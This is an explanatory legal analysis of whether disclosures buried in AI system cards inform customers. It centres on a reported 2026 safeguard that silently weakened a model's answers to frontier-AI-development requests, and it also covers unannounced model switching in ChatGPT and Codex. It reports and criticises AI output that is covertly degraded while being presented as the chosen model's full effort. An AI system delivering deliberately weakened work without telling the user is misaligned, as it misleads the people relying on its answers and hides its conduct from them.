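# Disclosures buried in AI model documentation: their status under consumer-protection and contract law

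## What AI companies disclose, where they disclose it, and which laws apply

Companies that develop large AI models publish technical documents about them. The longest, which most developers call a system card, comes out with the model and describes the developer's tests, the risks they revealed and the safeguards the developer added. Some system cards also disclose safety interventions, meaning anything the company does to block, weaken, reroute or alter a model's answer to prevent misuse or other harm. A customer can pay for the model and use it for months without opening the document. Consumer-protection and contract law determine whether the company has still told that customer about the intervention.

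The question became practical in June 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that made certain answers less useful without alerting the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company disclosed the safeguard in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. Anthropic reversed the policy a day after the release.

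### From the model card to the system card

The system card developed from the model card, a much shorter document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one to two pages. It suggested nine headings, including the model's intended use, its measured performance for different groups of people, its training data, and caveats. Its two worked examples covered modest systems, one that detects smiling faces in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the entry for uses outside the model's intended scope.

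Mitchell and colleagues, who originally proposed model cards, intended them for machine-learning practitioners, software developers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, policymakers, and "impacted individuals", who might use a card to understand a system that had affected them or to pursue remedies. The intended readers therefore included ordinary people, but mostly as people affected by another party's system.

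A model card describes a single trained model, while a system card covers a whole commercial product, which usually contains several models along with filters, rules and monitoring. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, reviewed these documents in March 2024. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had told the agency that such documents should describe the system because its effects depend partly on usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. By that reasoning, a system card is a natural place to describe safety interventions.

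At the time of that review, the documents followed no common standard. NTIA found that Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke down the training data by source, while the card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI declined to give the size of GPT-4. NTIA compared such idiosyncratic technical documents to dense privacy disclosures and concluded that they put a heavy burden on consumers and users. In a comment the agency cited, Berkeley researchers called long model and system cards very important but said they "are not serving the needs of users or affected people and communities."

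Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, shows how far the form has grown beyond two pages. Anthropic says a system card's purpose is to discuss a new model and whether and how it changes the company's most recent risk assessment, so the document is for people who follow those assessments. Most of the card covers test results on weapons-related biology, hacking, the model's own conduct and general capability. The account of what happens to a customer's flagged request takes up about a page near the front. Anthropic revised the card on June 11 and again on June 25. The first revision replaced the description of the disputed safeguard, so a customer who opened the card later that month would have read a different description from the one published at launch.

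Reading the whole card may not be enough either. The Norwegian research institute Simula compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that Anthropic gave more information than its competitors on some points but reported declines in certain safety results "quietly beneath a reassuring headline." The reviewers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

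### Refusal, visible fallback and silent degradation

Most of the relevant interventions begin with a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests for signs of misuse. The provider's response to a flagged request varies considerably.

Suppose a student revising for a toxicology exam asks a chatbot how a particular nerve toxin works, and the classifier flags the question. Under a refusal, the student gets no answer and sees that the system has declined. Under a visible fallback, a weaker model answers, and a notice on the screen names that model. Under silent degradation, the student gets an answer in the usual form, apparently from the model they chose, but the provider has deliberately made it less useful without telling the student.

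A student whose question is refused can rephrase it or open a textbook, and one who sees a fallback notice can give the answer less weight. If the answer is degraded without notice, the student has no particular reason to do any of these things, and may blame the model's ability or their own question.

Some products do not fit these types neatly. In September 2025, OpenAI tested a system that moved emotional conversations in ChatGPT to a different model. The Decoder reported that users were not notified, so this fallback was not visible to them. Providers may also restrict an account instead of an individual answer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns developers that they can temporarily lose access if suspicious traffic exceeds certain thresholds, and that in some circumstances this can affect a whole organisation.

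### Where a user could learn of an intervention

A provider can disclose what it does to answers in at least six places, which differ in who sees them and when.

| Place | Who normally sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Product screen | Anyone using the app or website | At the moment of the request |
| API response | The developer whose software sent the request | With each request |
| Launch announcement | Prospective customers, journalists, existing customers who follow the news | Around the release |
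| Help centre | Users who go looking for an explanation | Usually after something unexpected has happened |
| Terms of service and usage policy | Every customer has the opportunity; few take it | At sign-up, and when the company changes them |
| System card | Researchers, journalists, regulators, competitors, a small number of customers | At release, and after each revision |

Anthropic currently shows an on-screen notice when a request falls back to another model and labels the response with the name of the model that produced it, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. OpenAI has used messages such as "This content can't be shown" and a notice that a request needs additional safety checks and may take longer, according to its help pages.

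An API, or application programming interface, lets one company's software send requests to another company's model, and disclosures made through it take the form of data. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what a developer receives when a classifier declines a request: a normal response with a field marking it as a refusal, a category such as "cyber" or "bio", and usually a sentence of explanation. If the developer has switched on automatic fallback, the response also names the model that answered. The person using the finished product sees none of this unless the deployer, the business that built the product on the model, passes it on. A provider may therefore have given its direct customer full notice without any notice reaching the person who relies on the answer.

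Launch announcements reach people while they are deciding whether to buy. In its announcement of Fable 5, Anthropic said that requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor) would go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and promised that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs." It referred readers to the system card for the wider set of safeguards. The announcement did not list the safeguard that silently weakened answers.

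Help pages contain details that the other places leave out. Anthropic states on one help page that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. It also discloses there that it charges for some requests it refuses before producing any output, namely those stopped by its biology, distillation and frontier-model classifiers. A customer would probably want to know that before paying, but few people consult a help centre before they have a problem.

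The terms of service and the usage policy are the documents a customer formally accepts. Anthropic describes its usage policy as a list of prohibited uses and requirements for high-risk ones, and notes in the system card that using Claude to develop competing models already violates the terms. Customers cannot learn from a ban alone that the company will respond to the banned use by quietly giving worse answers.

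### General notice and case-by-case notice

Disclosures also differ in whether a reader can use them to tell which requests an intervention affected. A general notice states that a kind of intervention exists but not when it applies, while a case-by-case notice appears when the intervention happens and identifies the affected request.

The original Fable 5 system card gave only general notice. Software developer Simon Willison preserved the launch-day text in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). Anthropic wrote that its safeguards against work on frontier language models, the most advanced models of the kind behind chatbots, "will not be visible to the user", and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A customer who read the passage would have learned that the practice existed and roughly which subjects it concerned, but could not have told whether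 Anthropic had weakened a particular answer about, for example, training infrastructure.

Case-by-case notice can also lack detail. When a refusal does not fit a named category, Anthropic leaves both the category and the explanation empty, so the developer learns that a classifier declined the request but not why. Customers also need general notice, because case-by-case notice arrives only after they have bought access. A drug-development company, for example, needs to know before choosing a model that most of its questions will go to a weaker one.

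### The legal questions and who can raise them

Deception is the most obvious legal ground in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the FTC asks whether something a company said, left out or did would probably mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their choices about a product. The difficult question for system cards is whether a truthful passage in a long report can correct a misleading impression that the product or its advertising has created.

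A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh, even if it creates no false impression. An intervention that nobody can detect is hard to avoid. A contract claim depends on what the parties agreed, specifically whether a customer who clicked "accept" also accepted the intervention and whether the company's descriptions of its product bind the company. Newer laws, including the European Union's AI Act and a 2025 California statute, require certain developers to publish documentation or supply it to authorities. A company that complies may want to argue that it has thereby informed its customers.

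Who can bring a claim depends on the law. Only the FTC can enforce the federal ban in section 5 of the FTC Act; customers cannot sue under it. Each state has its own consumer-protection statute, which the state's attorney general can enforce. Nearly all of these statutes also let private plaintiffs sue, though the conditions vary. A contract claim belongs to the parties to the contract. In the European Union, national authorities such as Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, police misleading commercial practices, while the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Competition and Markets Authority enforces consumer law in the United Kingdom, and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission does so in Australia.

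Legal protection depends heavily on whether the user is a consumer or a business. European rules on unfair commercial practices protect people acting outside their trade or profession, so they generally don't cover a freelance programmer who uses a model for paid work. Many American state statutes limit private suits to purchases for personal or household purposes. Section 5 is broader, and the FTC has applied it to practices aimed at small businesses. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reported the agency's warning that companies selling access to language models may break the law if they deceive "customers or users" about data collection. Australia's general ban on misleading conduct also protects businesses.

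The distinction between consumers and business users could decide a case about silent degradation. According to the text Willison quoted, Anthropic expected its original safeguard to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The safeguard targeted tasks such as designing chips for machine learning, and most people who do that work are professionals with business accounts. Consumer law may therefore give the least protection to the users with the most concrete complaint, which would make contract law more important than in a dispute over an ordinary subscription.

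As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether a system card alone gives users adequate notice. The startup Legion did sue the US government over Fable 5, but its suit concerned an export-control directive that had cut off access to the model, as Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* reported.

The closest thing to official guidance is the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, from July 2026. In it, the FTC suggests that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers its AI system's output against their reasonable expectations. Truthful statements about the system's aims might prevent this, but they would have to make clear that the company is putting other objectives ahead of what consumers requested or would expect. The law firm Steptoe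 interprets the proposal to mean that boilerplate disclosures are unlikely to be enough, and finds little in it about what would be. The comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

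## The Claude Fable 5 case and other interventions users were not shown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. On the same day it gave a small group of vetted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. The launch announcement and one of the accompanying developer guides listed three areas in which the company would restrict Fable 5's answers, and the system card, also part of the launch material, described a fourth.

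### What customers could read at launch

In the announcement, Anthropic promised to discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn" and then covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Readers had little reason to think the list was incomplete. The announcement also referred to a "wider suite of safeguards" in the system card, and Anthropic could argue that this pointed customers to the missing item. But many readers would probably have taken the phrase to mean older safeguards, because it came straight after the promise to cover every new one.

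Anthropic also said in the announcement that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions the model's performance was "effectively the same as that of Mythos 5." The fourth safeguard did not use fallback, so sessions it affected could still count among the 95%. If Mythos 5 ran without that safeguard, the comparison was wrong for the affected sessions, though they made up a very small share of the total.

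Developers who used the model through the API had more detailed instructions. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide Anthropic published on launch day, said that automated checks ran on every request and blocked requests "in three areas". It gave a reason code for each area and recommended one field in the usage record as the reliable way to tell which model had answered. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* added that the response to a declined request would identify the classifier responsible. The same page told customers without access to Mythos 5 that Fable 5 "offers the same capabilities".

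Neither guide mentioned an intervention that would leave no sign in the response. The checks the guides recommended could not have revealed the safeguard, because it involved no refusal or change of model.

### The fourth safeguard

Section 1.5 of the system card described the fourth safeguard. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a post written the day after the release, reproduces it in full.

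Anthropic wrote that it had introduced "new interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Its examples were building pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), building systems that spread training across many computers, and designing chips for machine learning. The company could weaken an answer by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals, or retraining a small part of the model. Fable 5 would still write the answer itself, and the user would see no notice.

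In the same passage, Anthropic assured readers that the interventions would not affect most coding work and would change little about the model's behaviour except its usefulness for developing frontier models. It also wrote that "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests." That sentence fits poorly with a plan to make certain answers less helpful, though Anthropic may have meant only that users would get an answer and not a refusal. A customer who found the passage could have thought the interventions would be milder than Anthropic planned.

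Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and it expected that traffic to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could therefore have been large, even though the share of all traffic was small. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected roughly 30% of it (0.03 divided by 0.1). If they sent ten times the average, it would have affected about 3%. The passage didn't estimate this share, so an AI developer reading it could not have judged how much of its own work would be affected.

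Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because recent models can speed up AI development. It did not want to help other developers build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards," although it admitted it was uncertain how severe the risk was. It also argued that a technical restriction would be effective against the developers most willing to break the ban on competing models in its terms of service. These reasons did not explain why users should not know when the safeguard applied to them.

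A customer who read only the card's executive summary and the opening of its introduction would have missed the passage. In both places, Anthropic mentions only biology and cybersecurity when it describes Fable 5's additional safeguards. The changelog lists no revision to either description.

### The objections

Critics found the passage within hours, and some objected to the restriction itself. Goldman quoted Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit research group Fast AI, as complaining that Anthropic was allowing itself to use its best model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, suggested that the policy would hurt people who apply AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House policy adviser, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety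 to justify monopolistic behaviour.

These objections would apply equally to a restriction that Anthropic had announced prominently. Others concerned the secrecy. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert protested losing access to leading models "in an under the table fashion." *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, accepts that Anthropic was entitled to impose the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, even though they frustrated users. It identifies the system-card passage as the damaging part. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with its maker's goals. He believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced such an intervention.

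*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* makes the most detailed practical case against secrecy. Classifiers make mistakes, and Anthropic's earlier ones had often flagged harmless requests. Users who saw those errors could report them, and their reports helped the company make the classifiers more precise. Users could not report errors made by a hidden safeguard. Anthropic could also have widened the safeguard later without outsiders noticing, because users could not have distinguished a broader restriction from an ordinary decline in quality.

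Uncertainty about the safeguard's scope also affected people whose work might never have triggered it. The researchers the post's author consulted could not tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, because much technical research on AI safety closely resembles frontier development. They were therefore reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. This evidence comes from a small group of expert acquaintances, but it suggests that more customers would have wanted to know about the safeguard than received weakened answers because of it.

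The post raises a possible defence, that hidden safeguards are harder to evade, but questions why Anthropic would then show its safeguards against cyberattacks, which seem more critical. It also calls the omission from the announcement "quite misleading", because Anthropic had listed the areas its classifiers covered and promised to inform users. This was the reaction of a specialist who had read both documents closely. A court or regulator would want to know how ordinary customers understood the announcement, but the published reactions came mostly from researchers and developers.

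### The reversal

By June 10, Anthropic had told Goldman that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might now see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a fuller explanation that Anthropic posted on its X account for developers. Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. It could aim an invisible one more narrowly, which had allowed it to release the model quickly "with very few false positives." The company therefore presented secrecy as a way to restrict fewer harmless requests. That motive is more sympathetic than a wish to mislead, but it also means that Anthropic had considered a visible safeguard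 and chosen the hidden one partly to save time.

In the statement, Anthropic promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 "starting this week" and that API users would receive a reason for each refusal. It conceded that users "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." It did not offer to identify the answers it had already weakened or to contact the organisations concerned.

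Section 1.5 of the June 11 system card revision describes a classifier that triggers fallback in the same way as the others. In the changelog at the front, Anthropic says it updated both the safeguard and its description. It also removed a footnote about the alignment of models running the earlier safeguard, meaning how well their behaviour matched what their developers intended. The changelog does not reproduce the old wording of section 1.5, so customers need copies made by others to see exactly what the company first disclosed.

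Page 250 of the revised card, in a chapter on the model's possible welfare, still contains a short account of the withdrawn version. Anthropic explains there that the safeguard modified Claude's capabilities while the model was running. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what the company called apparent distress in the model, but the launched version did not increase those signs of distress. The account gives no measurement of how much worse users' answers became.

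In a comment on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, one reader said that, after the change, they were moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Its work was good enough that the reader would not have noticed the switch without being notified. This is a single anecdote, and it concerns a fallback rather than the withdrawn safeguard, but it gives some reason to doubt that even knowledgeable users can detect a weaker answer from its quality.

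### The current rules for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

The Fable 5 safeguard is no longer hidden. In its help centre, Anthropic now lists frontier model development as one of four areas in which its checks "are intended to visibly fall back" to another model. Its examples of this development are systems that train models across many computers, chip design, and low-level programming for certain non-standard chips. Users can turn off automatic switching, so that a block pauses the conversation instead, and they can report a block that seems mistaken.

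The API has a corresponding reason code, "frontier_llm". Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger it. According to the documentation, the company may send a flagged request to a less capable model or decline it, depending on the model and the category, and fallbacks are visible either way.

At launch, Anthropic told developers that it would not charge for a request refused before any output. It now charges for these refusals in some categories, including frontier model development, to deter large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It says it chose categories in which it measures few false positives. A researcher whose harmless request triggers the frontier-model classifier can see the intervention, but may have to pay for both the refusal and the second model's answer.

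Anthropic's other documents are less up to date than the help centre. Anthropic has added notices to the launch announcement about a later suspension and return of both models, but the announcement still lists three areas covered by its classifiers. The system card for Fable 5.1, dated September 1, lacks the separate section on novel safeguards that appeared near the front of Fable 5's card. Its introduction gives biology and cybersecurity as the examples of restricted areas. A customer who wants a complete list would do better to consult the help centre than the opening pages of either model's card.

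The help page and the developer documentation name Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 but not Fable 5.2, the latest model, so they do not establish how Anthropic handles these requests on that model.

### Hidden changes in other products

OpenAI had faced a similar complaint in September 2025, over the test that moved emotional conversations in ChatGPT to a different model. At the start of that month, it had announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a model that reasons for longer before it answers. Users who read the announcement had general notice, but ChatGPT did not show them on screen when a switch occurred. After users noticed the switches, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said publicly that they applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Users could therefore check which model was answering, but they had to suspect a switch first.

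A related dispute arose in early 2026 over Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When automated checks flagged possible hacking by someone using the newest coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could send the request to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI described this in its developer documentation. But programmers doing legitimate security work could also trigger the checks, and they could not tell from the documentation which of their requests had gone to the older model.

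In both OpenAI cases, the user received the normal output of a different model. Anthropic's original plan for Fable 5 went further, because the company would have altered the chosen model's own performance while still presenting the answer as that model's work. Asking which model was active would not have revealed the change, since the truthful answer would still have been Fable 5.

At launch, even Anthropic's visible fallback was not always marked in streamed answers, which many applications display piece by piece as the model writes. Bricken and colleagues told developers that if a classifier blocked a streamed request before any output appeared, the retry on Opus 4.8 would be "invisible" and no event in the stream would mark it. A developer could still find the switch in the usage record that came with the finished answer. Users of the developer's product would have learned of it only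 if the developer had checked that record and displayed the result. According to the current documentation, such an answer now begins with a marker that names both models.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had also changed Claude Code, its programming tool. Goldman reported that the company made the changes quietly and that developers complained of worse performance. She did not connect the changes with preventing misuse, so they are not clearly a safety intervention. But a customer who pays for a tool and gets worse results without explanation has much the same complaint whatever the company's motive. A safety purpose may matter more when a court or regulator weighs a practice's benefits against its harm.

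### The facts behind a legal claim

A claim over the original Fable 5 safeguard would depend heavily on what the customer had read. Someone who relied on the announcement had seen three safeguards, a promise of notice and a favourable comparison with Mythos 5. The technical guides covered the same three areas and gave developers checks that could not detect the fourth safeguard. A customer who had read section 1.5 knew that the safeguard existed and roughly which work it targeted, and could have chosen another model. That customer would have a weak claim to have been misled about the policy, but still could not have identified an affected answer.

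Customers also paid in different ways. API users paid $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to Fable 5 and $50 per million it produced. The launch material listed no discount for answers the company had deliberately weakened. Anthropic stated in the announcement that subscribers to the Pro, Max and Team plans had Fable 5 at no extra cost until June 22. By then the company had withdrawn the hidden safeguard. Subscribers would find it harder to show that they paid specifically for Fable 5 during those days, although some might have bought or kept a subscription because of the new model.

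Several facts that a claimant would need are not public. Anthropic estimated how much traffic the safeguard would affect but did not publish a count of the requests it did affect. It also has not publicly stated the hour it switched the safeguard off or how much the safeguard reduced the quality of the weakened answers. Affected customers cannot supply this information because the safeguard left no trace they could see.

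Anthropic's records may not fill the gap either. The company announced at launch that it would keep all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days and then delete it in almost all cases. Unless an exception applied or it kept separate logs of what its classifiers flagged, Anthropic would have deleted the requests and answers from those first days in June by mid-July.

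## Deception law in the United States: can a long report correct a misleading impression?

A company can be liable for deception under US law even if it states nothing false, and publishing the truth somewhere does not always protect it. Both rules matter for Fable 5, because Anthropic listed three safeguards in its announcement and described the fourth only in the system card.

### The three elements of deception

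The FTC still uses the test it set out in its *Policy Statement on Deception* of October 1983. The company's statements, silence or conduct must be likely to mislead consumers, and the agency judges this from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The practice must also be material. The FTC (2016), restating the test for advertisements disguised as news, explained that a practice is material if it is likely to affect consumers' conduct or decisions about a product.

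The FTC does not have to find a person who was misled, because the practice need only be *likely* to mislead. It also does not have to prove that anyone was injured, as an outline of advertising law from the Association of National Advertisers (ANA, 2025) points out. Nor does it have to prove intent. Anthropic's explanation that it hid the safeguard to restrict fewer harmless requests would therefore not be a defense to a charge of deception, although it would matter under the separate test for unfairness.

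Under the 1983 statement, a reading of an advertisement can be reasonable even if most consumers do not share it, and a practice is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If a seller aims at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. Its example is a prescription-drug advertisement addressed to doctors, which it would judge by what doctors know.

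The FTC presumes that express claims are material, as are implied claims the seller meant to convey. It also presumes that omitted information is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that ordinary consumers would need it to evaluate the product. It normally treats information on subjects such as cost and performance as material.

The FTC and the courts consider the net impression of a communication, so a literally true sentence can be deceptive in context. In its 1983 statement, the FTC warned that accurate text may not remedy a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline. It also said that a seller who makes first contact through deception may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. If Anthropic's announcement was misleading, the chance to read the system card before buying would not necessarily cure the deception.

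### Half-truths and pure silence

A half-truth is a true statement that misleads by what it leaves out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a securities case, the Supreme Court gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. A child who says nothing about it commits a pure omission, while one who admits only to having had dessert tells a half-truth. The Court held that investors could sue for half-truths, but not for pure omissions, under the rule at issue.

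Consumer law also distinguishes misleading omissions from pure silence. Under the FTC's 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, an omission is misleading if the seller leaves out information needed to keep a claim or a reasonable expectation from misleading consumers, but not every omission is deceptive, even if consumers would benefit from the information. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC decided to treat pure silence mainly as a question of unfairness.

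It had practical reasons for doing so. A seller who tells a half-truth has created the false belief and can correct it by adding a few words. A seller who has said nothing may have customers whose mistaken beliefs came from elsewhere, and the facts that some customer might want to know are unlimited. The deception test also does not weigh the cost of disclosure against its benefit, as the unfairness test does. If the deception test covered all silence, companies would have to disclose every material fact, whatever the cost.

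Silence can still mislead when the circumstances lead people to infer something from it. In the 1983 statement, the FTC reasoned that anyone who sells a product implies that it is fit for the purposes it is sold for, so failing to disclose that it is unfit is deceptive. A claimant could argue that a Fable 5 user who had seen an on-screen notice when a biology question went to a weaker model might reasonably have assumed that nothing had interfered with an answer that came without one. Anthropic's notices for three kinds of intervention would then have made its silence about the fourth more misleading than if it had never shown any.

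Private claimants face different rules about omissions, and these vary by state. In California, they usually must show either that the omission contradicts something the company said or that the company had a duty to disclose the omitted fact. The California Court of Appeal found such a duty plausible in *Collins v. eMachines* (2011), in which buyers alleged that the company had sold computers with a faulty chip that could corrupt data saved to floppy disks. Silently weakened code is comparable because the customer gets output that looks normal but cannot be trusted. However, the chip was a defect in every affected machine, whereas Anthropic designed its safeguard to act on a narrow set of requests.

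### Truthful fine print

The best-known appellate decision on fine print and net impression is the Ninth Circuit's *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006). Tushnet (2006) recounts in *Misleading checks work -- until the FTC catches you* that the company's subsidiaries mailed 4.4 million offers of internet access to individuals and small businesses between 1999 and mid-2000. Each contained a check, usually for $3.50, attached to a form that resembled an invoice. Small print on the back disclosed that depositing the check meant agreeing to pay a monthly fee for internet service.

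About 225,000 recipients deposited the checks, and fewer than 1% of them logged on to the service. The court took this as strong evidence that most did not know they were buying anything. It held that an offer can mislead through its net impression "even though the solicitation also contains truthful disclosures." This offer gave the impression of a small refund or an outstanding bill, and the accurate text on the back did not correct it.

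Two of the defendants also argued that the FTC had to prove that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. The Ninth Circuit rejected this because that requirement applies to unfairness claims, not deception claims. For the same reason, Anthropic would not have a separate defence if it argued that customers could have protected themselves by opening the system card, though that argument might help to show that readers were not misled.

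The company in *Cyberspace.com* had to pay over $17 million in consumer redress. The FTC could not obtain that money the same way now, because the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the provision the agency had relied on authorises only injunctions. *AMG* did not change the *Cyberspace.com* ruling on fine print.

Later cases have followed the same approach. EDebitPay marketed a "Century Platinum" card that looked at first like a credit card with a $10,000 limit but was really a membership in an online shopping club. The Ninth Circuit upheld a contempt order against the company's owners despite the fine print, Courthouse News reported. *Beats plausibly deceived consumers with Android feature claims* (Tushnet, 2026) describes a suit over headphones in which an "almost entirely illegible" disclaimer about compatible hardware did not help the seller.

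All of these disclosures were at least close to the offer. The *Sears Holdings Management* case, which the FTC settled in 2009, concerned a truthful passage deep inside a long document, which is more like a disclosure in a system card. In 2007 and early 2008, the company invited visitors to the Sears and Kmart websites to join an online community. It offered $10 to those who installed research software, and told them the software would track their "online browsing."

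The software also recorded what people did during secure sessions, including the contents of their shopping carts, online bank statements, prescription records and some details of their web-based email. Sears accurately disclosed this in a licence agreement that each participant had to accept. The description began at about the 75th line, in a box that displayed ten lines at a time. The FTC alleged that this was inadequate, given what Sears had told people more prominently. The settlement required Sears to disclose the tracking clearly on a screen separate from any licence agreement or privacy policy, and to destroy the data it had collected.

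Anthropic's disclosure was weaker than Sears's in one respect, because Sears participants had to click to accept the licence agreement and could scroll through it without leaving the page, while Fable 5 customers could sign up without seeing the system card. Anthropic could reply that tracking was the whole purpose of the Sears software and affected everyone who installed it, whereas the fourth safeguard was a marginal feature of a general-purpose product. *Sears* is also a consent settlement, which shows how the FTC interpreted the law but does not bind a court.

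### Front labels and back labels

Private suits over food and household products have produced more detailed rules on when a company may rely on information printed elsewhere. The main decisions come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and apply California consumer law. They concern whether a judge can dismiss a claim before hearing any evidence.

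In *Williams v. Gerber Products* (2008), Gerber sold "Fruit Juice Snacks" for toddlers in packaging that pictured oranges, peaches, strawberries and cherries. The snacks contained no juice from those fruits, only white grape juice from concentrate, and their two most prominent ingredients were corn syrup and sugar. A lower court dismissed the case because the ingredient list was accurate. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that shoppers who see a misleading claim on the front of a box should not have to look for the truth in small print on the side. The court said that shoppers expect an ingredient list to give more detail that confirms the front, so a company cannot use the list to correct a deception.

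The manufacturer won in *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023). The company sold shampoo and conditioner labeled "Nature Fusion", with a picture of an avocado on a leaf. The plaintiff claimed that this suggested a natural product, although many ingredients were synthetic. The court considered the phrase ambiguous because it could mean that the product was wholly natural, that it mixed natural and synthetic ingredients, or something vaguer. A shopper could resolve the ambiguity by reading the ingredient list on the back of the bottle.

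After *McGinity*, companies had an incentive to call any front label ambiguous. *Whiteside v. Kimberly-Clark* (2024) limited that argument. The case concerned Huggies baby wipes that were sold as "plant-based" but contained some synthetic ingredients. The court held that a label is ambiguous only if reasonable consumers would necessarily need more information before concluding that it makes a particular claim. It allowed the plaintiff's claims about packages with no qualification on the front to proceed. It upheld the dismissal of the claims about packages on which an asterisk after "plant-based" led to a statement that the wipes were at least 70% plant-based by weight.

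A company's position is therefore strong if its headline leaves an obvious question open, or if it marks the headline as qualified and puts the qualification nearby, but weak if the headline answers the question and details elsewhere contradict that answer.

### *Kahn v. Anthropic*

A court recently considered where Anthropic puts qualifications to its advertising. Karl Kahn, a subscriber in Washington, D.C., sued the company in June 2026 over usage limits on its Max subscriptions, which it advertised as providing "5x or 20x more usage" than the cheaper Pro plan. A second subscriber, Solomon Smith, later joined. In the *Order on Motion to Dismiss* of November 6, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the Northern District of California allowed part of the case to continue.

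The advertised multiples were true of each five-hour session. But all subscribers also had a weekly limit, and the Max plans' weekly limits were not five or 20 times Pro's. *Class Action Complaint* (Kahn, 2026) calculates the difference from emails Anthropic sent subscribers in July 2025, which gave the hours of Sonnet 4 use that most could expect.

| Plan | Price per month | Advertised usage | Weekly hours of Sonnet 4 | Weekly usage compared with Pro |
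|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $17–20 | n/a | 40–80 | 1x |
| Max 5x | $100 | 5x Pro | 140–280 | 3.5x |
| Max 20x | $200 | 20x Pro | 240–480 | 6x |

Anthropic had sent each group of subscribers only the figures for their own plan, so nobody could make the comparison without seeing other customers' emails. Kahn also alleged that one fully used five-hour session on the most expensive plan consumed 15% of the weekly allowance, so fewer than seven such sessions would have exhausted it.

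Anthropic replied that customers should understand the multiples as applying to each session. According to Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026), the company argued in its motion to dismiss that the plaintiffs could reach their reading only through "impermissible leaps". Anthropic disclosed on its website that Max plans had both weekly and per-session limits. An asterisk after "more usage" on one of the main sales pages led to a qualifying statement.

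Tse did not think this settled the matter. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act (CLRA) prohibits advertising that could mislead a significant portion of the public or of the targeted consumers, acting reasonably. Courts rarely decide that a claim fails this test before hearing evidence. They do so only if the advertisement itself makes deception impossible to prove, a standard Tse took from *Whiteside*. Tse reasoned that because subscribers paid monthly, they could plausibly have understood "20x more usage" to mean 20 times as much per month.

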